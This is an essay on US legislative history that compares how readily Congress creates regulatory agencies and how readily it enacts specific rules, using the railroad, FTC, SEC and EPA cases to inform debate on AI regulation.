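# Creating a regulatory agency versus enacting specific rules: which is easier to pass, and what that means for AI

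## The choice between a new agency and a specific rule

A legislature that wants to change how an industry behaves can pass a specific rule, which requires or prohibits named conduct. Or it can pass a structural reform, which creates or redesigns a public body and lets that body decide later what firms must do. The U.S. Congress has long done both. In the Sherman Act of 1890, it outlawed contracts and conspiracies in restraint of trade and left prosecutors and judges to apply the ban. In the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, it set up a new body, soon renamed the Civil Aeronautics Board, to decide which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge.

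One view is that a new agency is generally easier to pass than a specific rule. Its supporters say a new agency divides the interest groups that would unite against a targeted ban, postpones the decision about who pays, and shifts blame for unpopular decisions from elected politicians to appointed officials. The law professor Aram Gavoor made a related argument about artificial intelligence after Senate hearings in May 2023. In The Hill's *A tale of two AI futures*, he argued that a new AI agency would be "more likely to secure legislative consensus" than extra powers for the Federal Trade Commission or the Federal Communications Commission. His comparison was with existing agencies and did not cover specific rules.

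### Why structure might be easier

The best-known basis for the idea that interest groups don't fight over government structure is the political scientist Theodore Lowi's *Four Systems of Policy, Politics, and Choice* (1972). Lowi sorted statutes by how directly the government coerces people and by whether it acts on individual conduct or on the surroundings in which people act. A ban on fraudulent advertising directly coerces individual advertisers. He called this regulatory policy and expected organised interests to bargain over it. Setting up a new agency coerces people only remotely and changes their surroundings. He called this constituent policy and expected political parties to fight over it.

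Lowi had decent evidence about regulatory bills. The House added at least two significant amendments over the sponsor's objections to 67 percent of the 15 he counted, and to none of the 22 distributive bills, which hand out subsidies and public works. He had very little evidence about new agencies. In a note to the essay, he concedes that he left out constituent policy because it was too complicated for a first attempt. His main example of the type is Franklin Roosevelt's economy bill of 1933, which cut government salaries and veterans' compensation, and only strenuous party discipline kept dissident Democrats in line on it. Lowi's prediction is about who fights over a bill, and party fights are not obviously easier to win. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 is also awkward for him, because it created a new commission, yet he treats it as a regulatory law, one that Congress rewrote heavily.

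Other writers doubt that interest groups lose influence. McCubbins (1983), in a thesis drawing on case studies of statutes such as the Toxic Substances Control Act, proposed that the structure of an industry and the preferences of its interest groups largely determine what form regulation takes. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a central AI regulator could become a legal chokepoint where every affected profession and industry lobbies for its own restrictions. That lobbying would happen after the agency exists, so the agency could still be easy to create. The prospect of it might even help a bill pass, if enough groups expect to benefit from the agency.

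The argument about blame rests on what legislators want for themselves. Gersen's *Designing Agencies* (2011) lists several aims that might guide them when they design an agency, including maximising political credit, minimising blame and stopping a future legislature from changing the policy. It does not measure how often each aim operates, which would be hard to do because politicians rarely admit to avoiding responsibility. Delegation, the grant of power to an agency to make binding rules within a general mandate, may help legislators achieve these aims, but it always carries the risk that the agency will make policy they dislike. Formal theories of delegation from the 1980s onward start from this trade-off.

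A less cynical explanation is that Congress creates agencies because they know things it does not. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* gives this specialisation as the usual reason. Gavoor noticed the same motive in 2023, when senators broadly agreed that many of their colleagues knew too little about AI to regulate it without delegating. A vote for an agency can therefore reflect a lack of knowledge as easily as a wish to avoid a fight, and the voting record can't distinguish the two motives.

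### The path of a bill

An American bill must survive a series of veto points, stages at which somebody can stop it. A committee in the House or the Senate must release it, then the full chamber and the other chamber must pass it, and both must agree on one text before it goes to the president. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter on interest groups, stresses that a loss at any stage kills a proposal. The chapter cites the political scientist Paul Burstein, who drew a random sample of the policy proposals before Congress in 1989 and 1990 and found that most of them failed.

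The hardest stage is usually the Senate floor. Ending debate on most bills requires a vote called cloture, which needs the support of 60 of the 100 senators. PolitiFact dates the procedure to 1917, when the Senate set the threshold at two thirds of those voting, and the Senate changed it to three fifths of all senators in 1975. Objecting has also become easier. Since the early 1970s, the Senate has carried on with other business while a filibuster is pending. Some scholars think this encouraged silent filibusters, in which nobody holds the floor, according to Ballotpedia's *Filibuster and reconciliation in the United States Congress*.

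The SAVE America Act, an election bill, illustrates the effect. The House passed it by 218 votes to 213 in February 2026, and President Trump called it his first priority, but it stalled in the Senate for lack of votes (Legislative Procedure, *Republicans Don’t Need Cloture to Overcome SAVE America Act Filibuster*). Reaching cloture will not be much easier in the next Congress. Greene (2026) reports in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?* that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, four short of cloture, and that they disagree about changing the rule.

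A president can veto a bill, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. RedState's *Thune Begs in Humiliating Fashion After Schumer Makes Devastating Announcement* (2026) relays the point that abolishing the filibuster would not change this requirement, because it comes from the Constitution. Because of the veto, Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) suggests that even sweeping reform might achieve little until 2029.

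A bill that bans a practice and a bill that creates a commission must both clear all of these hurdles. Since the formal process is the same, if bills that create agencies do pass more easily, it must be because fewer of the people who could block them want to, or because those people want to less strongly.

Sponsors can get around the usual route by attaching a measure to a bill Congress is almost sure to enact, such as the annual defense authorization. This works for a rule or an agency, and *Assessing the Lay of the Land* describes it as a way to get a proposal through before opponents notice. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain measures by simple majority. The Daily Herald reported that Republicans used it in 2026 to fund immigration enforcement, but that measures must satisfy complicated budget rules. Those rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental,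 so an agency's funding has a far better chance than a ban on a business practice.

Executive action favors new bodies over specific rules more than any other route does. A president can set up an office or task force by order, without a vote, but the new body starts with no legal authority over firms, and he cannot give it any. LSU Law's *The Delegation Problem* states the principle that an agency can exercise only the power that Congress gives it. A president can, however, direct an existing agency to use authority it already has.

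### Who pays and who benefits

Whether anyone wants to stop a bill depends a good deal on who bears its costs. Coglianese, in an essay on the economist George Stigler's theory of regulation, explains that business so often wins because individual voters have little reason to learn about a policy or act on it, while a firm with a large stake has strong reason to do both. James Q. Wilson, a Harvard political scientist, turned this idea into a typology that sorts policies by whether their costs fall on a few identifiable people or are spread across the public, and does the same for their benefits. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong 1982), a review of a book that Wilson edited, gives the names of the four combinations.

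When both costs and benefits are diffuse, they produce majoritarian politics, and Wilson counted the passage of the Sherman Act as a case. When both are concentrated, they produce interest-group politics, as in workplace safety, which sets unions against employers. Concentrated benefits with diffuse costs produce client politics. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board kept out new competitors and protected airline profits for decades, while each passenger paid a little more. Concentrated costs with diffuse benefits produce what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics, since somebody has to mobilise a public that would otherwise stay quiet. Car safety is an example, and Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, reports that Wilson cited the car safety laws of the 1960s as evidence against Lowi, because Congress passed them over the objections of well-organised business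 groups.

*Assessing the Lay of the Land* ranks types of politics by how likely a proposal's supporters are to succeed. Client politics gives them the best odds, followed by interest-group politics, with the other two types far behind. By the chapter's own account, this ranking is based on observation and common sense, not hard data. If it is even roughly right, the 1938 law is poor evidence that agencies pass easily, because according to the same chapter, Congress meant the board to favour airlines from the beginning. The law's passage is therefore little guide to the prospects of an agency that the industry fears.

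The typology sharpens the argument about postponement. A targeted ban makes clear who will bear the costs, so it creates a concentrated opponent as soon as it is introduced, while a broad mandate does not. The legal scholar Peter Schuck, whose objection DeLong repeats, asked what Wilson's scheme predicts when, as is common, nobody knows how costs and benefits will fall. Wilson described some regulatory statutes as so vague that they are little more than a "general hunting license". Such vagueness could weaken opposition from companies that cannot tell whether they will be targeted. But it could also frighten them more than a modest rule would, and an industry with good lawyers will probably guess whether it is a target. Neither Wilson nor Schuck settles which reaction is more common.

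Postponing the specific rules can harm the people the law is supposed to protect. *Liberalism at Work*, a study of the federal workplace safety agency, argues that when Congress left protection to the agency's standards and enforcement, it exposed workers to the short-run balance of political forces. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) estimates that a new executive agency could take years to create, and its licensing criteria would then need public notice and comment before they took effect. Opponents who lose the vote on the agency get another chance at each of these steps, and some may let the bill pass for that reason.

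### A body and its powers

"Agency" covers several kinds of organisation. A department is a large executive organisation under a single head whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. Wilson recounts in *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State* that the first Congress gave the president sole power to remove such heads, after Vice President John Adams broke a tie in the Senate. A bureau is a unit inside a department. An independent commission has several members who serve fixed terms, which is meant to keep it at some distance from the White House. In 1971 a presidential advisory council wanted to replace most of the commissions it studied with single administrators whom the president could remove at will. A task force is usually temporary and borrows its staff and authority from elsewhere.

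None of these labels shows whether a body can compel anyone. Binding power is the legal ability to make rules, license, inspect, fine or block a product, and bodies differ widely in how much of it they have. AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* notes that investigative authority alone varies from agency to agency, and that agencies also issue guidance that firms may ignore. A prominent new body can have little binding power, as the White House homeland security office did in 2001. Its director, Tom Ridge, had a few assistants and no authority over any other agency's budget, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Mighty Tool to Wage War*, existing agencies responded to him slowly if at all.

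Two questions therefore need separate answers: whether the law creates a body, and whether anybody gains binding power. Together they give four options.

| | Binding power | No binding power |
|---|---|---|
| **New body** | A regulator that can license, fine or set prices, such as the aeronautics board of 1938 | An office that advises, tests or coordinates, such as the homeland security office of 2001 |
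| **No new body** | A rule that courts or an existing agency enforce, such as the Sherman Act, or new powers for an existing agency | Voluntary guidance from an existing agency, or no action |

People who say agencies are easier to pass than specific rules are often comparing an office that can only advise (top right of the table) with a ban (bottom left). We should expect the office to pass more easily, because it imposes no burdens on anyone. The claim becomes interesting, and doubtful, when the new agency has binding powers (top left).

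### Comparing like with like

The laws of 1890 and 1938 cannot show which form is easier to pass, because they dealt with different problems nearly half a century apart, and both passed. Counting every agency and rule that Congress has enacted would not help much either. Sponsors choose the form they think will pass, so the counts partly reflect how well they guessed. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* makes the same point about lobbying tactics, using the example of a baseball pitcher who chooses each pitch to suit the batter, so that no single type of pitch predicts strikeouts, however good it is.

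The best available evidence comes from paired cases, in which the same legislature considered both a specific rule and a new or redesigned agency for the same problem. Because the members, lobbies, president and public mood are roughly the same for both proposals, a difference in outcome is more likely to come from the form of the proposal. However, these cases are few, and they are not experiments.

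Crises make it hard to compare how easily agencies and specific rules pass. According to Gustavsson's summary, Wilson held that governments adopt important new policies only after a shift in opinion, and he traced such shifts to dramatic events, unusual leadership, new elites and ideas in the press. A crash or a scandal makes both an agency and a rule easier to pass. An agency that passes afterwards may therefore owe its success to the disaster, and a rule might also have passed if anyone had pushed for it.

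A rule and an agency are also seldom equally strong. If a legislature rejects a strict ban and accepts a commission with a small budget and no power to fine, the commission may have passed because it was weak. The threat of the ban may also have persuaded industry to accept the commission, in which case the proposed rule deserves some credit for the result. Many statutes contain both a rule and an agency, which makes it hard to tell which part kept the support of the legislators and groups that passed the law. The most informative cases are those in which the same legislators created an agency with real binding power but did not pass a similarly strong rule on the same problem.

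## 1887 to 1934: Railroads, unfair competition and the stock exchange

Between 1887 and 1934, Congress created three commissions that became models for later agencies: the Interstate Commerce Commission for railroads, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for competition between firms, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for the stock market. Each time, members also considered a bill that put the main restrictions in the statute itself, and the final law combined the two approaches. The useful evidence is therefore in the bargaining, especially in which prohibitions became powers that a commission could choose whether to use.

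### Railroads, 1878 to 1887

In the 1870s, many American farmers and merchants had only one railroad within reach, and it charged them high prices. A railroad could charge more for a short trip on a line with no competitor than for a much longer trip between two big cities served by several lines. Railroads also gave large customers secret refunds, called rebates, and formed pools, in which competing companies shared traffic or revenue so that none had a reason to cut prices. John Reagan, a Texas Democrat, sponsored a bill that banned all three practices and left enforcement to the courts. The House passed it in December 1878 but the Senate did not, and the two chambers repeated this pattern for most of the next decade.

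Shelby Cullom of Illinois proposed the Senate's alternative. His select committee began its inquiry in 1885, and its 1886 report helped persuade Congress to act, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*. Cullom's bill also prohibited rebates and discriminatory rates, but it was more flexible about the rates and did not mention pools. Its main feature was a commission to enforce the law.

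American Heritage's *The Controversial World Of The Regulatory Agencies* describes two kinds of railroad commission that states had already tried. In Massachusetts, from 1869, a board that included Charles Francis Adams investigated, published its findings and relied on persuasion, with the legislature able to act if that failed. Commissions in the upper Midwest set maximum rates and fought the railroads in court to enforce them. Someone who voted for "a commission" in 1886 could have had either kind in mind.

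Railroads and shippers disagreed about the form of the law as well as its content. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1989), in *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice*, assumed that railroads wanted high prices on both short and long routes. Railroads therefore opposed a ban on pools and a limit on short-haul prices, and they preferred a commission to rules that courts would enforce. Shippers all opposed pools and the commission, but they split over the short-haul limit. Those on monopoly lines stood to gain from it, while those west of Chicago already benefited from competition on the long routes. The shippers' positions fit poorly with the idea that a specific rule unites interest groups and an agency divides them.

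Both sides also cared about who would control the enforcers. The Senate would confirm the commissioners and could expect some influence over them, according to Law & Liberty's *Competition Between Courts and Agencies*, and Reagan's supporters feared that the railroads would gain influence the same way. The railroads themselves had asked for a commission. According to Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, a history hostile to regulation, Albert Fink testified for the railroads before the Senate in 1879. He accepted a ban on rebates and a requirement to publish rates, but he wanted the law to legalise pools and have a federal commission oversee them.

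The House chose Reagan's bill over Cullom's on July 30, 1886, by 134 votes to 104. *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation* (Poole and Rosenthal, 1993) breaks the vote down by region and party, and its totals include pairs (absent members who had announced which side they were on). Members from the former Confederacy backed Reagan's bill by 57 to 4. Republicans from New England, the Middle Atlantic states and the West backed Cullom's by 56 to 1, and Democrats from the same regions backed it by 14 to 10.

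Poole and Rosenthal then tried to predict how each member voted. They got 81 percent of members right using the economic traits of the member's district, such as railroad capital and the value of farm land, and 92 percent using the member's general position on economic questions, which they estimated from his whole voting record. Guessing the majority side every time would have been right for 56 percent. The voting record includes the railroad votes, which slightly favors the second method, though Poole and Rosenthal report that their results hold when they vary the set of votes. The commission therefore drew its support from the members who usually sided with large corporations, not from a new coalition that cut across the usual divisions.

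It is less clear what ended the deadlock. In October 1886, the Supreme Court ruled in the Wabash case that states could not regulate interstate railroad rates, so nobody regulated them. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast gave this ruling a large role. Poole and Rosenthal reply that the floor debates before October already showed that some bill would pass, and *American Heritage* likewise reports that by the 1880s practically every interest group involved had accepted federal regulation. The encyclopedia entry *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)* counts more than 150 bills over nearly twenty years.

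The final Act took most of its prohibitions from Reagan and its administrative structure from Cullom. It banned rebates, pools and charging more for a shorter trip than for a longer one on the same line. The short-haul ban applied only under "substantially similar circumstances", and the new five-member commission could grant exemptions from it. On January 17, 1887, the House voted 137 to 113 against taking up this compromise. Four days later it accepted it by 230 to 48, with the New England members evenly split.

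Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast expected railroads to favour the compromise, but Poole and Rosenthal point out that members were less likely to vote for it the more railroad capital their districts had and the higher the return on that capital. In Connecticut and Rhode Island, where returns were exceptionally high, the estimated chance of a yes vote was below one half. If these votes reflect what the railroads wanted, they preferred Cullom's bill to Reagan's but would rather have had no law than the compromise that Congress passed.

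The new commission was weak. It could hear complaints, investigate, demand annual reports and find a rate unreasonable, but it could not impose penalties or set a new rate. To make a railroad obey, it had to sue in federal court. That is why groups that wanted strong controls found the Act so restrictive, according to the University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act*. In 1897 the Supreme Court confirmed that the commission could not set future rates, and Congress did not grant it that power until 1906. The 1887 Act inspired a well-known model by the political scientist Morris Fiorina of why legislators delegate, but Congress at first delegated rather little.

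### Unfair competition, 1911 to 1914

In Standard Oil (1911), the Supreme Court read the Sherman Act as banning only unreasonable restraints of trade, and critics complained that the law had lost its certainty and force. *Unfair Methods of Competition under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission* (Werden, 2023) traces the reform bills that followed. Some senators wanted to name practices that courts would presume unreasonable. Francis Newlands of Nevada wanted an interstate trade commission modelled on the railroad commission, but his bill contained no new prohibition. In 1913 a Senate committee called it intolerable that judges tested each restraint by their own economic opinions, and it recommended a commission. Werden remarks that this would leave the decision to even fewer people.

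Woodrow Wilson campaigned for president in 1912 against government by "commissions of experts" and in favour of definite law. In January 1914 he asked Congress for two measures that followed from this position. The Clayton bill would prohibit specific practices, and a separate trade commission would collect facts about business and make them public. On June 5 the House passed a bill to create such a commission. Raymond Stevens, a first-term Democrat from New Hampshire, had objected that the commission could only investigate and recommend. His own bill, drafted by his friend George Rublee, a lawyer, banned unfair competition in general terms.

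Rublee obtained a meeting with the president. He recalled decades later that Louis Brandeis, the president's unofficial adviser, unexpectedly took his side and the president agreed. On June 13 the Senate commerce committee, now chaired by Newlands, replaced the House text with a version that included Rublee's clause. The clause declared unfair competition unlawful and left the commission to decide what counted as unfair. Within a few weeks, the proposed commission had gone from having no binding power to being able to order firms to stop competing unfairly.

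The committee explained in its report that it had considered defining the unfair practices one by one, but decided against it because there were too many and businesses could invent others after Congress had written twenty into the law. Newlands repeated the argument on the Senate floor. In a memorandum to the president, Rublee also argued that the same practice can be harmful in one setting and beneficial in another. Instead of a list, he proposed a test: competition is fair when a firm wins by being more efficient, and unfair when it shuts out rivals whose efficiency would otherwise have kept them in business. Senator Henry Hollis read the full memorandum to his colleagues without saying who had written it.

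The Senate debated the bill for 28 days, and spent most of that time on this clause. James Reed of Missouri said that it gave the commission more power than any king had possessed. George Sutherland, who later sat on the Supreme Court, argued that the commission would be legislating whenever it declared a practice unfair for the first time. William Borah of Idaho pointed out that commissioners would now judge conduct by whatever economic standard they favoured, which was what reformers had found intolerable in judges. Albert Cummins of Iowa, who had written the 1913 report, answered that "unfair competition" was less vague than "restraint of trade", a phrase that courts had applied for years. Opponents attacked the breadth of the mandate more than anything else, so the broad wording did not weaken the opposition.

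Meanwhile the list of prohibitions lost much of its force. The Clayton bill at first declared certain practices illegal outright, but compromises left provisions that firms could easily evade, according to EBSCO's *Federal Trade Commission Is Organized*. The House version had made it a crime to charge customers different prices to injure a rival. The final Act dropped the criminal penalty and prohibited the practice only where it might substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. It put the same condition on tying contracts, which stop a buyer from dealing with the seller's competitors. These were specific rules in name, but someone had to judge the effect in each case, and Congress gave much of that work to the new commission. An annual report by the FTC lists four Clayton Act prohibitions among its duties, including those on price discrimination and tying.

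The Senate approved the final commission bill by 43 votes to 5 on September 8, 1914, and the House followed two days later without a recorded count, according to the encyclopedia entry *Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914*. The Senate was more divided than that margin suggests. Werden notes that most of the senators who had voted against the Senate's earlier version did not vote on the final one.

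Sources disagree about whether business wanted the commission. *Competition for Antitrust* argues that the National Civic Federation, a group with strong business ties, was crucial in founding it, and that this fits the pattern of regulatory capture, in which an industry uses its regulator for its own purposes. Werden's evidence points to a different source for the most important clause. He shows who drafted it, who took it to the president and when the committee adopted it. Both accounts could be true if business wanted a commission but got a stronger one than it had asked for. Even so, the FTC is a poor example of an industry's second-best choice, because the weaker option was the House's fact-finding body, and it was reformers who rejected it.

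The FTC's early years disappointed those reformers. According to the text in HistoryCentral's *Federal Trade Commission* (1914), the Act provided for five commissioners, no more than three from one party. The president named Rublee as one of the first, but a hostile senator and his allies opposed him, and he served only 14 months without being confirmed. In 1920 the Supreme Court ruled that the courts would make the final decision on what counted as an unfair method of competition. Werden concludes that the commission came to base its decisions largely on Sherman Act law, so the separate standard that senators had debated for a month was never clearly defined.

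### The stock exchange, 1934

The Securities Exchange Act allows the clearest comparison of the three, because its first draft and final text deal with the same practices. Reformers blamed the crash of 1929 on speculation with borrowed money. Investors who bought "on margin" paid part of the price and borrowed the rest. Loans to brokers had grown from $1.5 billion in 1922 to $8.5 billion in 1929, according to the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Securities Exchange Bill of 1934* (1934), and they fell by $3 billion in the first ten days of the crash. On February 9, 1934, President Roosevelt asked Congress to regulate the exchanges.

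Two lawyers, Benjamin Cohen and Thomas Corcoran, wrote the bill that Senator Duncan Fletcher and Representative Sam Rayburn introduced. It was full of fixed rules. Buyers would have had to put up at least 60 percent of a stock's price, and offenders would have faced fines of up to $50,000 (New Zealand Herald, *Stock Exchanges*, 1934). The bill would also have banned floor trading, in which members of an exchange buy and sell on its floor for themselves (Jennings, *Self-Regulation in the Securities Industry*, 1964). Another clause would have barred brokers, who trade for customers, from also acting as dealers, who trade for themselves. It applied to every member of a national exchange and every broker who traded through one (Saperstein, *Report on the Feasibility and Advisability of the Complete Segregation*, 1936). This was meant to remove a conflict of interest, because a broker with his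 own shares to sell may recommend them to his customers.

Four months later, most of these rules had become powers.

| Practice | First draft, February 1934 | Final Act, June 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying on margin | Buyer pays at least 60 percent | Federal Reserve Board sets the figure, with a more lenient standard as a guide |
| Floor trading | Ban | SEC may regulate or prevent it |
| Specialists, members who handle the orders in particular stocks | May execute only fixed-price orders and may not trade for themselves | SEC may restrict their trading |
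| Acting as both broker and dealer | Ban | Duty to tell the customer, a limit on credit for new issues, and a study by the SEC |
| Sham trades to create an appearance of activity | Ban | Ban |

Richard Whitney, president of the New York Stock Exchange, led the opposition. He explained the bill to the senior partners of the biggest brokerage houses, whom he had called in, and they wired warnings to 1,200 branch offices, according to Time's *Read the Bill!*. Whitney argued that small businessmen would suffer as much as large ones. The presidents of the New York Curb and the Chicago exchange soon copied his methods. The encyclopedia entry *Securities Regulation* reports that he also warned corporations that the government could use the bill to "dominate and actually control" them.

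The campaign reached companies with no obvious stake in how brokers worked. The SEC Historical Society's archive lists a telegram of protest from the American Safety Razor Corporation. On March 26, Roosevelt wrote to Rayburn that no similar proposal of his in the past year had faced a more highly organised drive. He insisted on high margins and definite powers of supervision, and asked that nobody weaken the bill.

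Rayburn's committee reported on April 27 that its original bill had dealt specifically with a number of admitted abuses. Representatives of the exchanges, it wrote, "constantly urged a greater degree of flexibility" and argued that such complicated matters needed administrators with discretion. The committee wrote that the exchanges had objected to any rule on specialists in the statute, so it had adopted their suggestion of giving the commission power over specialists. It dropped the separation of brokers from dealers because dealers had little business in 1934, and it feared that most firms, if they had to choose, would give up dealing and leave nobody to sell new securities.

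The committee had also heard suspicions that the exchanges wanted the statute to grant broad discretion so that they could later challenge it as an unconstitutional delegation of legislative power, but it chose to believe in their good faith. The suspicion had some plausibility, because in 1935 the Supreme Court struck down parts of another New Deal law on that ground.

The lobbying was only part of the explanation, since Roosevelt's administration was also divided. A committee under John Dickinson, the assistant secretary of commerce, had recommended in January 1934 that a new federal authority license the exchanges and leave most of the initiative to them. Dickinson told Congress that a government that tried to police everything directly would break down. According to Jennings, he admitted there was some truth in the charge that self-regulation was a way to avoid regulation.

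The committee still kept flat bans on sham trades, false statements meant to move prices, and short selling by company insiders. It also refused the exchanges' proposal for a regulator with seats for the industry, arguing that experts should be "on tap but not on top". The surviving bans were mostly on practices that were hard to defend in public, while the rules that would have changed how exchange members earned a living were left to the regulator's discretion.

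The House passed the bill on May 4 by 281 votes to 84, according to Voteview's *73rd Congress > House > Vote 102*. In that version, the Federal Reserve Board would set margins and an enlarged FTC would do the rest, so the House majority had accepted delegation to existing agencies. The SEC came from a Senate amendment by Carter Glass of Virginia, who thought the FTC had been too severe in enforcing an earlier securities law. Business interests backed the amendment because they hoped to have more influence over a new body, according to the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days*. James Landis, the FTC commissioner who had overseen the drafting, opposed it because business might gain that influence, but he lost. The new commission was a structural concession to the industry, but a limited one, because Glass gave the exchanges no seats on it.

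The result was clearly Wall Street's second choice. *Time* (1934) described Whitney as travelling to Washington on behalf of a lost cause, hoping only to loosen restrictions he could not prevent. By that measure he did well. *Time* reported that the final House vote took 20 minutes, and that brokers were pleased to find the new margin standard was lower than the New York Stock Exchange's own for dozens of stocks. The first draft had united brokerage houses, smaller exchanges and manufacturers against it, while the revised one gave them much less to oppose. This is the best support in the three cases for the view that delegation softens opposition. It also shows the drawback, since opposition eased after the opponents had won most of what they wanted.

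The SEC used its new powers cautiously. Under its first chairman, Joseph Kennedy, it drew up trading rules in 1935 and asked the exchanges to adopt them as their own, which most did. Specialists kept the right to trade for themselves. Saperstein's draft for the study Congress had ordered reported that members of the smaller exchanges widely believed separating brokers from dealers would force those exchanges to close. In June 1936 the SEC declined to recommend separation for trading outside the exchanges (Scheffey 1936).

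According to Jennings, the suggested rules did not work well because floor traders and specialists dominated the exchange's governing board and were reluctant to punish one another. In 1937 a new chairman, William Douglas, publicly threatened direct regulation, and by May 1938 the New York exchange had reorganised its government, with a paid president and members to represent the public. Whitney's brokerage firm collapsed in the same period. The SEC (1938) found that he had pledged customers' securities for his own loans, the kind of abuse the 1934 draft had tried to make harder.

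Jennings, writing thirty years after the Act, called the SEC "a rather tame watchdog". By then it had overridden an exchange's rules only once, and it did not propose a binding rule of its own to restrict floor trading until April 1964. Some proposals for AI now borrow its system of supervised industry self-regulation. The Federal Reserve Board used its power under the same Act more boldly. In 1946 it raised the margin requirement to 100 percent, far above the 60 percent that the exchanges had fought to keep out of the statute, and so ended borrowing to buy listed stocks for about a year.

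## 1970 to 1978: Environmental, workplace and consumer agencies

In the 1960s Congress mostly dealt with new hazards one at a time, with separate laws for flammable fabrics, dirty rivers and coal mines. Between 1970 and 1972 the federal government gained three general regulators: the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. In the same years, Congress did not enact a proposed consumer protection agency, although it would have had no power to regulate anybody. Presidents can no longer create an agency the way Nixon created the EPA.

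### How a reorganization plan took effect

From 1932 to 1984, with gaps, Congress let presidents reorganize the government through a faster process than ordinary legislation. Under the version in force in 1970, which dated from 1949, the president sent both chambers a plan to move, merge or create offices. The plan took effect after 60 days unless a majority of either chamber voted to disapprove it. Members could not amend the plan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The President's Reorganization Authority* (2001).

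An ordinary bill dies if Congress does not act on it, but a plan took effect unless its opponents assembled a majority against it in one chamber before a deadline.

A reorganization plan was a shortcut, but it could not create new legal authority, so an agency set up this way had binding power only if it inherited that power from an older one. From 1964, plans could not create departments either, a limit Congress added after President Kennedy had tried and failed to set up a department for urban affairs.

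The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* lists 115 reorganization plans that presidents submitted from 1939 to 1980. Of these, 93 (81 percent) took effect and Congress rejected 22. The count leaves out two unusual episodes. In January 1933 the House rejected all 11 of Herbert Hoover's reorganization orders, partly because he had lost the election and members did not want to bind his successor. Congress then let Franklin Roosevelt reorganize for two years without any special procedure for vetoing his changes.

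An 81 percent success rate is high, since most ordinary proposals fail. But the comparison overstates the method's advantage, because presidents chose which plans to send and many were minor. The 2001 study attributes the early successes to a consensus that the president deserved help in managing his own branch, and to plans that were plainly organizational.

The rejected plans show that structure itself can cause conflict. Three of Truman's would have turned local postmasters, customs officials and U.S. marshals from political appointees into career staff, and senators were thought to have influence over those jobs. Congress twice refused to let Truman raise the Federal Security Agency to a department, then let Eisenhower do it in 1953 under a nearly identical proposal.

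### The EPA and the Clean Air Act

President Nixon sent Reorganization Plan No. 3 to Congress on July 9, 1970. The idea came from an advisory council of businessmen led by Roy Ash. The plan took water pollution control from the Interior Department, air pollution control from the health department, pesticide registration from the Agriculture Department and radiation standards from the Atomic Energy Commission, and put them under one administrator.

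Chet Holifield, the California Democrat who managed the House debate, estimated that 5,600 employees would move and only seven posts would be new. In the Congressional Record (1970), he said the president could shift functions "like moving checkers" but could not expand them.

Several farm organizations wanted pesticide registration to stay in the Agriculture Department, and its transfer to the EPA was a loss for them. John Erlenborn, an Illinois Republican, cited pesticides as an example of one department both promoting and regulating an activity. But the department's own under secretary testified for the transfer, and the farm groups did not mount a serious campaign against it. In 1972 the EPA used the transferred authority to end most uses of the insecticide DDT. This is good evidence that moving a power can hurt an organized interest without provoking the resistance a ban would have met.

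John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who supported environmental regulation, was the plan's main opponent in the House. He objected that it left out sewage grants in two departments and everything that the Defense and Transportation departments did. He predicted that officials would spend more than a year, and probably at least two, choosing offices and reviewing policies while doing almost nothing about pollution. His own bill to create a Department of Environmental Quality would have had to pass as ordinary legislation.

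Erlenborn conceded that a larger merger, including the Forest Service and parts of the Army Corps of Engineers, might be more logical, but asked how far it would get in that Congress. Resistance from established agencies limited the plan more than resistance from polluters did.

On September 28, the House debated a resolution to disapprove the plan, with an hour set aside for general debate. The committee that brought the resolution to the floor recommended defeating it. Durward Hall, a Missouri Republican, pointed out that the plan would have taken effect if the committee had done nothing. He disliked "vetoes in reverse" on principle but supported this plan. According to EBSCO, neither chamber disapproved the plan. The EPA opened on December 2.

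On the day of the House debate, a House-Senate conference was already considering a strict, specific rule on part of the same problem. The Clean Air Act amendments required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 90 percent by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by the same share a year later. Congress wrote the percentages and dates into the statute, although the industry protested that it lacked the technology. The bill had passed the House with one vote against and the Senate 73 to 0. Nixon signed it on December 31.

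In this case, the agency and the targeted rules passed within a month of each other. Carmakers were the kind of small, rich and well-organized group that is supposed to defeat targeted rules, but they lost. Public concern was high after the first Earth Day in April 1970. According to the Nixon Foundation, Nixon also knew that Senator Edmund Muskie, the front-runner for the 1972 Democratic nomination, had made the environment his issue. Muskie led the Senate's work on the clean air bill, and he and Nixon each had a reason to outdo the other.

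The Act also created new powers over firms, which the plan did not, and it relied on the new agency to set national air quality standards and enforce the limits on cars. The EPA's later reputation as a powerful regulator owes more to statutes like this one than to the plan that founded it.

The specific rule proved hard to stick to. The EPA gave carmakers an extra year in 1973, and Congress postponed the deadlines in 1974 and again in 1977.

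### How the route closed

Congress became less comfortable with reorganization plans over time. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat who chaired the House committee responsible for them, argued for years that they let the president make law without a vote of both chambers. Some members also suspected presidents of using them for proposals that could not pass as bills. In 1979 President Carter planned to rename the Interior Department and add the Forest Service to it, in effect creating a new department. According to a Senate report, his administration openly admitted the idea would fail as a bill. He never submitted the plan.

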